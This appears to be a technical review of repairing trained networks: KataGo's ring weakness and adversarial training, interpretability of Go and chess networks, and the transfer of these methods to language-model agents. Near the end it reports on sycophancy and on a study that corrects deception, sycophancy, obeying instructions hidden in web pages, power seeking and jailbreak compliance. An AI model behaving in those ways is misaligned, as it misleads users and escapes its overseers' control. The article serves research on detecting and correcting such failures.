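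In principle, a language model that can describe both the faulty policy and an optimal one can find the fault by comparing them, but it seldom did so in a single reply. It might work better to ask for the two descriptions separately and compare them with an ordinary program. Another option is to discard the faulty network and compile a new one. This looks far more reliable than repair in this game, although the writing and repair tests used different cases.

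Four repairs out of 18 is not a trivial result. An evolutionary search that started from the faulty networks changed every weight, but repaired none of the six after 1,000 exact evaluations of the policy's value and only one after 10,000. The results are also compatible with the repair of the simulated car, because Astra is a much stronger model and Takehi and colleagues gave it the policy's score and a recording of a failed episode. The recording shows roughly where the behaviour goes wrong, which Crayton's model had to infer from the weights.

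### Damage and proof

Crayton's networks play one small game, so they have few other abilities to damage. The benchmark *WeightBench* (2026) also covers larger networks. It limits computation and the number of edits so that language models can't succeed by trial and error. In its tests, language models could write working control policies from scratch, but lacked the precision to patch a fault or compress a large language model without catastrophic collateral damage.

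For small enough problems, one can prove that an edited policy is safe instead of only testing it. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies model checking, a method from software engineering, to networks that choose the action with the highest output. Once the policy is fixed, only chance and any opponent's choices can vary, so a model checker can go through every reachable state and compute, for example, the exact probability of ever entering a forbidden one. Unlike a match, this would catch damage in a state that comes up once in a million games.

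The number of reachable states limits this kind of proof more than the number of weights does. A chess endgame with king and rook against king has fewer than $64^3=262{,}144$ arrangements for each side to move, so one could check whether an edited network that uses neither search nor the history of earlier positions still wins against every defence. Full chess has more than $10^{40}$ positions, which makes such a check impossible. The proof, like a match, has to be repeated after every edit.

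If the network's preferred action is unavailable, the paper's tool, COOL-MC, substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. An edit could therefore make a network choose illegal moves and still pass, if the substitutes happened to be safe.

### What a chess or Go network would require

Printing Leela's 95 million weights in Kundu's most compact format would take about 250 million tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), far too many for one prompt. But size alone doesn't rule the method out, because a language model can also inspect a network by writing programs. Astra did this to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about eight times as many weights as Leela. The edit took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including a service outage (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*).

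A bigger obstacle may be that faults in game-playing agents can be much rarer. Qwen ran out of space in 93% of its answers on the mathematics test, a problem its developers had already warned about, so almost any sample of questions would show whether an edit had helped. A chess network that declines certain sacrifices fails in a tiny fraction of positions, so someone would have to give the language model enough of those failures, along with ordinary positions to reveal any damage. Even with Qwen's obvious fault, success was erratic. Maier reports that Astra reached 48.1% with a budget of 50 test runs but only 14.1% with 25, and Takehi and colleagues made only one attempt at each budget.

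The language model would also have to understand computations that nobody has labelled. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the inputs of the game networks Astra identified had labels such as "agent" and corresponded to squares of the grid. This made the first layer fairly easy to read. The inputs of a chess network are just as clear, but the override that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela is in the late layers. Kundu reports that Claude could read structures it recognised, such as known controllers, but tended to guess when asked what a network was trained on. In 47 of 56 runs on simple control tasks, it named whichever standard task matched the number of inputs and outputs.

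Replacement is not an option for a strong chess or Go network. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, found hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning in the Go network that Astra wrote. Nobody has a hand-written set of rules to compile that plays as well as KataGo's network. The language model would instead have to change a small part of the trained network and leave the rest working, which is the task at which Crayton's model did worst.

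A useful next experiment would be to plant a known fault in Leela, for instance by weakening the head that carries information back from a future move, and ask a language model to find and undo it. The original network would provide the right answers, so researchers could score the diagnosis, the repair and the damage separately, as Crayton did, before trying the method on an error of unknown cause.

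## Adversarial training in Go compared with internal analysis

After researchers found a serious weakness in KataGo, its developer responded by training it further. Other researchers have analyzed the internals of Go networks to see how they evaluate the positions that expose this weakness. Go is therefore a rare case where we can compare retraining on failures with trying to understand their cause.

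### How KataGo misjudges a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. Much of the skill is in seeing early whether a surrounded group can escape capture. The Go program KataGo judges this extremely well for almost every shape, but not for a group that forms a closed ring, which it often rates as safe when the opponent is about to capture it.

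In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to exploit KataGo by training a second network solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The attacker first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured. A human amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

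The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 rounds of search (*visits*) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo used 10 million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Otherwise the attacker plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones.

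More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. In ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But attackers trained against deeper search set their traps more moves in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

### Training on ring positions

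In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where this attack was under way. He chose positions from the attacker's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, to keep the network from simply learning that every ring will be captured. He wasn't sure that such a small share of games would have any effect.

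Adversarial training corrected the targeted error in KataGo over several months. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits.

Adversarial training worked much less well on related errors. When Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the defended network, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring, but now in the middle of one side of the board rather than in a corner. The retrained attacker also became worse at beating the undefended KataGo, winning 56% of games instead of 97%. It had apparently specialised in the rings that KataGo's adversarial training did not cover.

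### New attacks on later networks

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo networks that had received much more of this training. The table includes the earlier results for comparison.

| Network | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
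| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The figures at 4,096 visits show that more than a year of training on rings had not removed the weakness. Each attacker had different training, so the rise in these figures doesn't mean that the defence made KataGo weaker.

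The gift attack exploits a different error. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, predicting that it can capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead comes back to life. After the researchers reported this, Wu found that older KataGo networks misevaluated the same positions.

In February 2024 he added positions from the new ring attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the new ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. The attack with the larger ring, trained against the May network, then succeeded. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an earlier online account of the research, had compared the process to squeezing a balloon.

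The attacks also remained computationally feasible. In 2023, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that their attacker would need 10,000 days of computation on one V100 GPU to win 90% of games against the defended network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues started from the retrained 2023 attacker, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network after 293 more GPU-days.

Another defence, meant to anticipate new attacks, alternated between training KataGo and training attackers for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the updated network. With at least a little search, each defended network soon beat the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker won 59% of games against the last defended network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

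The successful rings varied in size, location and the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but the network did not apply what it had learned from one variation to the next.

The defence did partly generalise. A fresh attacker, which started from an early version of the original one and had never trained against the intermediate networks, beat the final network in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Enough rounds might eventually cover all the rings, but computation is an obstacle because the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences.

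### What the defences cost in ordinary play

The nine rounds of training probably made the network weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original undefended network beat the final defended one in 66% of games, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Preliminary experiments had suggested this mixture of games would not reduce general strength. The extra games may not explain the whole loss, because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to simplify the work.

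KataGo's own correction changes the training much less. Only a small share of the self-play games, later a few tenths of a percent, are seeded, to try to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. It is hard to check whether this worked, because all the networks in KataGo's main run learn from the same pool of self-play games, so no comparable network trained for equally long without the seeded games. Later networks are stronger overall, but their extra training and better designs could hide a small loss of strength in normal games.

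Even a simple rule can have a measurable drawback. Wang and colleagues found an earlier attack that made KataGo, playing without search, pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They stopped this with a hard-coded rule that forbids passing until a pass can no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

Without search, the protected program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one, and with 2,048 visits it won 461 of 1,000. They describe it as about as strong as before, but if it lost the other games, it is about 30 Elo points weaker, and a gap that large over 2,000 games is very unlikely to be chance. The rule also introduced a new vulnerability.

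KataGo has continued to train, and its 2025 release notes, *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes*, report that the networks were still improving. Around August 2026 the project released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play significantly better with the same amount of search and misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but general strength has never been a good guide to how KataGo handles rings. Testing whether the new networks handle rings better would require attackers trained against those networks.

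### Why a ring might look safe

According to Wu, the network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone. This works if the group has ends. In a ring, the information keeps going round, and the network cannot detect that it has already been counted.

A much simplified model shows the effect. Suppose that stone $i$ in a chain touches $l_i$ liberties. At every update it receives one running total from the left and one from the right:

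$$L_i \leftarrow l_{i-1}+L_{i-1},\qquad R_i \leftarrow l_{i+1}+R_{i+1}$$

Both totals start at zero, and the stone's estimate of the group's liberties is $T_i=l_i+L_i+R_i$. In a straight chain of 12 stones, three of which touch one liberty each, every stone's estimate reaches the correct value of 3 after 11 updates. Further updates don't change it, because no counts arrive from beyond the ends of the chain.

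If the ends are joined to form a ring, each running total has gone around once after 12 updates and includes all three liberties, so the estimate is 6 or 7. After 24 updates the estimate is 12 or 13, although the opponent needs only three moves to capture the group. Breaking the ring at a single point makes the count correct again.

A network could easily learn such a method from self-play. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, Wu estimated that this simple counting would work in more than 99.9% of cases. Important rings appear in top professional games only once every few years. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea, though not necessarily in the details.

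KataGo receives liberty counts among its inputs, so the fault can't just be a miscount of the liberties on the board. It might instead involve liberties the group could gain later, or the enclosed spaces that make a group permanently safe. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, named after the researcher who beat KataGo by hand, another player objected that nobody had reverse-engineered the network to find out what it had learned. The objection is fair, because Wu inferred the faulty method from how programs judge test positions.

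Wu attributed the problem to a combination of rare examples and convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. To test the role of convolutional networks, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant points in a single layer. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. A retrained attacker then used rings to beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

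The weakness therefore doesn't depend on convolutions. A transformer can still learn to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, so the result doesn't rule out double counting. But it makes the lack of rings in self-play a more likely root cause and suggests that changing the architecture alone will not fix the error.

### What changes inside KataGo when the ring closes

Wang and colleagues looked for the misjudgement in KataGo's activations by comparing positions that have a complete ring with nearly identical positions in which the ring is broken. They changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the groups' liberties, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

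The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 of the 40-block network. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a hand-made position and, more faintly, in one where the ring was actually safe. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels did not stand out.

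They also compared the undefended network with one trained on rings, on the same position. The largest differences in layer 26 were in the same channels, and the pattern resembled the effect of breaking the ring. Retraining may therefore have made the network process a complete ring more like a broken one, which it usually judges correctly. If so, adversarial training changed a fairly specific part of the computation, at least in the few positions they examined.

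These comparisons do not show that the channels cause the bad evaluation. The two networks already begin to differ noticeably around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may only be where the problem's effect is strongest. They suggest the channels as a place for targeted interventions but did not try any. The obvious test would be to use activation patching to copy the two or three channels from the broken ring into the complete one and see whether KataGo's evaluation then reflected the danger.

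Even if that worked, the network might not represent rings. Double counting would also change the activations as soon as the ring closed, because the estimate of the group's safety would suddenly rise. The channels could contain only this inflated estimate, not the shape that produced it. To distinguish the two, one could train probes on many rings, some safe and some doomed, and check whether any layer contains the group's true status. If one does, a small edit might help the network use that information better. If not, the network probably needs more training.

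### How Leela Zero recognises a broken ladder

Another old problem for Go programs is the *ladder*, a chase in which the attacker leaves the defender only one escape at every move. The chase crosses the board diagonally and normally ends with a capture at the edge. But if one of the defender's stones lies in its path, the defender escapes and the attacker is usually left in a terrible position. Beginners learn this quickly, but it is harder for a network, which has to connect the start of the chase with a stone that may be on the other side of the board.

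*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, reads ladders. KataGo was unsuitable because separate code calculates ladders and supplies the results to its network. Leela Zero's network has 47 million weights and receives only the recent board positions and whose turn it is.

Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a stone blocked the ladder. Without the blocking stone, the policy gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7%, and with it 3.4% (both calculated from average log probabilities). Activations from the blocked board were then patched into the unblocked one. The effect of a patch was

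$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{open}}}{\log p_{\text{blocked}}-\log p_{\text{open}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the ladder move. A value of 0 means that the patched activations don't matter to the decision, and 1 means that they account for the whole difference. A value of one half would correspond to a probability of about 11.6%.

Du found that one channel in Leela Zero was overwhelmingly important for judging simple ladders. It appears almost as early in the network as it can, given how far information has to travel across the board. Du's result is stronger evidence than the KataGo comparison, because Du changed the activations and measured the effect on the move. But Leela Zero already judges these ladders correctly, and Du did not use the channel to correct its judgment of harder ones.

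A repair would need boards where Leela Zero overlooks a blocking stone. If the channel fails to respond on those boards, strengthening it could make the network detect the stone more reliably, or detect blocking stones that aren't there and abandon ladders that work. Du did show that direct changes can alter the network's moves predictably. The network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, and editing that information doubled the probability of a pass.

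KataGo's ladder code solves the problem by giving the network the missing information. Its developers could write the code without understanding any of the network's channels, because Go players already knew exactly what a ladder is and how to calculate one. This approach works well for a known gap in the network's abilities, but not for an error that nobody has noticed or can describe precisely.

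### Training on exact answers

Wu had to choose his training positions from known attacks. In smaller games, a solver can supply the right moves for any position, so training is most likely to work there. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests this in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

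They trained standard AlphaZero agents and agents with an additional term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}-\lambda\sum_a q(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s)$$

Here $p$ is the policy's probability for move $a$ in position $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. The target $q$ divides nearly all its probability among the solver's best moves. Self-play, tree search and the value targets stay the same. The table shows how often the agents chose one of the best moves, in 60 complete games per agent type and in positions reached by random moves.

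| Game | Complete games, standard | Complete games, with solver | Random positions, standard | Random positions, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |

On the 10-by-11 board, the agent trained with the solver played 60 games without a mistake but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. An opponent could exploit this by leading it into unfamiliar positions, much as KataGo's attackers do. The perfect score on the 9-by-10 board comes from only 34 positions, so the true error rate there could be about 8%.

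Performance improved less in Connect Four. The scores there are also a little harsh, because the solver ranks the fastest win highest, so a slower win can count as a mistake. In Chomp, Kong and colleagues tried giving the network several recent positions instead of one. This did not help, so the missing training signal seems to have mattered more than the missing history.

The researchers compared separately trained agents and did not correct a finished one, so their results are evidence about training rather than repair. They report average scores without counting regressions.

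### Combining the two approaches

Retraining has strong practical advantages. It has removed several specific attacks without requiring a correct theory of what happens in layer 26, and it can add a computation that the network lacks. Because KataGo's networks share their training games, networks of different designs became more resistant to the original attack at about the same rate. An edit to two channels would apply to only one network and would have to be worked out again for the next design.

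Adversarial training in Go has not covered enough forms of the error. Wu and the other researchers could describe the error in a sentence and had plenty of examples, yet the network kept learning narrower lessons than a person would. It isn't clear that a better internal explanation would have prevented this. Neither the KataGo comparison nor the ladder study has produced a repair of a bad move, and if a network never computes whether a ring is safe, there is little inside it to edit. When Leela's late layers reject a winning sacrifice, by contrast, an earlier layer has already ranked the right move first, so an edit would have something to work with.

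Internal analysis may be more useful for choosing what to train on. If double counting is the cause, the simplified model predicts that shorter rings should look safer than longer ones with the same number of liberties, because information can go round them more often. One could check this in KataGo's evaluations before retraining. If the prediction held, the training set could cover ring lengths systematically, with some lengths and inner shapes kept back for testing. If it failed, a training set built around double counting might miss the real problem.

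The layer-26 channels could also help find new attacks with less compute. A program could search for positions where these channels respond strongly, then check which of those positions KataGo misjudges. This would avoid training a new attacker each time, but it would only find errors that involve the same channels. Tseng and colleagues suggest a related method, latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs the activations and trains the network to give good answers anyway. This method doesn't require a complete game that leads to the failure, but some of the disturbances may not correspond to any possible Go position.

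The new positions would still need correct labels. KataGo's search is unreliable for evaluating rings, but exact solvers can settle some local fights. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that solved 83 of 106 textbook problems within five minutes each. In two of the seven problems examined closely, it found a valid answer that differed from the book's. A good repair could therefore fail a hand-labelled test by choosing a valid move that whoever labelled the test had missed. A ring that crosses half the board may be too large for such a solver, but smaller rings would be enough to test whether the network has learned the general rule.

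## Whether the findings carry over to language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a program repeatedly gives a language model the task, the latest observation and a record of earlier steps, then carries out the action that the model writes. The model produces text one token at a time, with one pass through its layers per token. Like Leela's newer networks, it is a transformer, so researchers can apply the same kinds of probes, patches and steering vectors to it. The findings may not carry over, though, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

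### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence that language models represent their future output comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

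This resembles the plan edits in Sokoban, where changing the activations for a later push also changed the steps before it. But here the plan is a single word, one line ahead, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of their poems.

A model might also represent a likely rhyme without preparing for it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore counts a representation as a plan only if it causes both the later word and earlier text that makes the word fit. A representation of "accountant", for example, must also make the model write "an" rather than "a". Some models meet this standard in such simple cases, but in couplets even large models seldom plan far ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features in models with 8 to 14 billion weights changes the rhyme and some of the words before it.

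In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested separately whether a future rhyme can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses it. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of a couplet's first line in three families of open models, and more easily in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Of the models they patched, only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) ran an experiment like Anthropic's on much smaller open models and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break in 8,640 composed lines. Its interventions almost always changed the next token, but their effect was gone six words later.

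*What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports that steering could change rhymes and answers to questions across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Part of the disagreement may come from the type of intervention. Patching transfers only what the model computed for another poem, while a steering vector can add information that the model would never have produced at that position. Successful steering therefore shows that a model can use a plan inserted at the line break, but not that it normally stores one there. An edit made for repair could thus control the output without revealing why the original output was wrong.

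### Right answers that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles for which Leela's network finds the right move in an intermediate layer but then plays a wrong one. Language models do something similar when a prompt contains mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2024) gave models classification questions preceded by worked examples, some with false labels. They applied the model's output stage to each layer's activations to see how the answer developed. Up to a certain layer, the intermediate answers were about equally accurate after true and false examples. In later layers, accuracy fell after false examples, so stopping the computation early gave better answers.

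They traced part of this fall to a few attention heads in late layers that copy labels from the earlier examples. Removing those heads narrowed the accuracy gap and had little effect on performance when the examples were true.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a related pattern for *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's wrong belief. When the user states a wrong opinion, the model's preference among the answers shifts in late layers towards that opinion.

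The override seems to carry over better than the other findings from board games, at least for questions with short answers. But it is harder to tell when an override is an error in a language model than in a board game. A losing chess move is bad whatever the players did earlier, whereas someone who labels cheerful reviews "negative" in every example may want the model to do the same. Removing the copying heads would make the model more truthful after false examples, but probably worse at following an unusual convention.

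### Locating a fact and editing it

Ideally, someone repairing a network would find the component responsible for an error and change it. In language models, researchers have tested this approach most directly with facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. In *causal tracing*, they add noise to the model's representation of the tower's name so that the model no longer outputs "Paris", then restore the original activations in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

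Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers where tracing locates a fact are also the best places to write a new one. They edited many facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The two were almost unrelated, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

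This makes sense because an edit can change the model's answer without changing the layer where the model normally computes it. An edit to a later layer can override the output of earlier ones, and an edit to an earlier layer can change the information that all later layers receive. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

Later research suggests that the answer depends on what counts as a good edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) looked for the components that retrieve a fact, rather than those with the largest effect on the output. Training only these components made the change harder to evade by asking the question in another format, and harder to reverse with further training. The location of an edit may therefore matter little for removing the target error but more for removing related ones.

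Edits can cause side effects wherever in the model they are made. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that edited models often fail to update facts that follow from the new one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and change which landmarks are nearby. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a series of edits can damage abilities such as reasoning and question answering, even when each edit succeeds.

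### A web agent that invents page elements

The most direct test on an agent concerns choosing an action that isn't available, a mistake that any chess program is built to prevent. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. The model received a list of the available actions at every step, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions in 300 episodes were not on the list. In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the page, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

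Many of the invented elements were search boxes or buttons that would have suited the agent's strategy if they had existed. The mistake also seems to be settled early. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted invented actions with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it scored a randomly chosen invented action above a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. This is some evidence that an agent's intentions can be read before it acts, although the probe covers only one step, not a plan for the whole task.

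Aghzal and colleagues then used the probe's weights as a steering vector, which they applied when the model started to specify the page element. At the best layer, this corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones.

They also tried to edit the responsible components. Earlier research had traced some false statements by language models to MLPs whose output outweighs that of the attention heads, which is another form of override. The researchers therefore tripled the output of selected attention heads and halved that of selected MLPs. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported rates, assuming that 32.6% of actions are invented before the change.

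| Change | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions broken | Invented actions per 1,000 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 326 |
| Steering with the probe's weights | 85% | 7% | 96 |
| All heads in layer 22, MLPs in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| Ten heads that differed most between valid and invented actions, same MLPs | 6.3% | 2.5% | 322 |
| Ten heads with the largest causal effect, same MLPs | 4.5% | 4.6% | 342 |
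| All heads in layers 22 and 27, same MLPs | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |

Editing heads chosen by their causal effect worked less well than editing heads chosen by correlation, and left the agent slightly worse than it was before the edit. The differences are small, but they agree with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tests do not necessarily identify the best place to edit.

Steering did much better, although how much it helps depends on how often the agent fails. If a share $p$ of its actions are invented, steering reduces the total only when

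$$0.85\,p>0.07\,(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above about 7.6%. An agent that invented elements in 3% of its actions would do so more often with this vector than without it, assuming the same rates.

The vector also lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues presented the same kind of action list as numbered text instead of JSON. The vector apparently encoded the format along with the mistake. An action counts as "corrected" if it is on the list, so the agent might still click an existing link that has nothing to do with Teslas.

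This particular failure has an easier solution. The program already has the list, so it could reject any action that isn't on it or let the model choose only among the listed ones, much as AlphaZero's policy gives probability only to legal moves. The study is more useful as a test of the diagnostic methods than as a way to build a better web agent.

### Why the diagnosis was harder than in chess

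Jenner and colleagues could change one piece on a chessboard and patch activations between the two positions. Aghzal and colleagues had no such pairs, because valid and invented actions usually come from different websites, tasks and histories. They tried to make pairs by deleting from the list the valid action that the agent had chosen, but the agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases. The two runs also led to different pages after one step, so later steps could not be compared.

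Patching did show that the action list matters. Restoring activations after disrupting the list recovered up to 36 percentage points of probability for the word "Search", compared with less than 2 points after disrupting the task description. But this doesn't identify which property of the list causes the agent's mistakes. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its history when the list was unreadable, so the source of the information varied from step to step.

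Breaking a component didn't reproduce the natural mistake either. Amplifying the MLP in layer 15 made the model write meaningless identifiers rather than plausible search boxes. In CoinRun, deleting a channel caused the failure that Hilton and colleagues had predicted from what the channel detects, but no single component in the web agent seems to play a comparable role.

### Language models trained to play tic-tac-toe

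The difficulty could come from the language models or from the web. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, removed the web as a possible cause by using reinforcement learning to train small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to play tic-tac-toe. The game has 5,478 legal positions, and a program can compute the best moves in all of them.

After training, the models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format. But the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in words. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, models chose corresponding moves only a little more than half the time.

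Training changed little of what probes could read from the network's activations. A probe for the strategic situation, such as having to block, had an AUC of 0.86 both before and after training. By contrast, AlphaZero's concepts became much more readable as it learned, but it started from random weights, while these models had already learned from a vast amount of text. Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the models rely more on information already stated in the prompt and did not add new strategic concepts. They read activations only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed concepts that the model works out in its written reasoning.

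A probe could also distinguish impossible boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models still played normally on the impossible boards. This is a particularly clear example of information that a network represents but doesn't use, and steering the network more strongly toward "impossible" might have no effect.

To find out where the model decides its move, Nagar and Tan patched activations from one board into another, using 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. With the patch in layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same patch in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. An edit in layer 25 is therefore much like an edit to the Sokoban agent's next-move channels, in that it can replace a bad move only if someone supplies the good one.

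### Ten alignment failures corrected mostly by training

The largest recent attempt to correct language models relied much less on understanding their internals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, following instructions hidden in a web page or document, and giving harmful answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents had up to 48 hours to propose methods, train a small open model for about 30 minutes per method, and use the scores to choose what to try next.

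The score for each safety benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

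Nearly all the methods were forms of training. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. Some methods also used knowledge of the model's internals. The jailbreak methods combined training with edits to a direction in the activations that controls refusal. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods used steering, typically to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then train the original to imitate the copy.

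Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search but allowed fewer methods. *Self-distillation* here means training the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself.

| Methods allowed | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

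Each row comes from one run, and the last run allowed other methods besides steering, so steering may not account for all of the final gain. Still, using steering to produce better training targets is probably the most promising way so far to combine internal repair with retraining. The steering vector can be crude because it isn't kept in the finished model, which is evaluated with ordinary weights.

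### How they checked for side effects

Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the original model's interval. This catches severe damage but can miss sizeable losses. With 500 questions and 60% accuracy, for instance, each interval extends about 4 percentage points either way, so a method that lowered accuracy by 8 points could pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that the chosen methods preserve general capability. They later changed this to "largely preserves".

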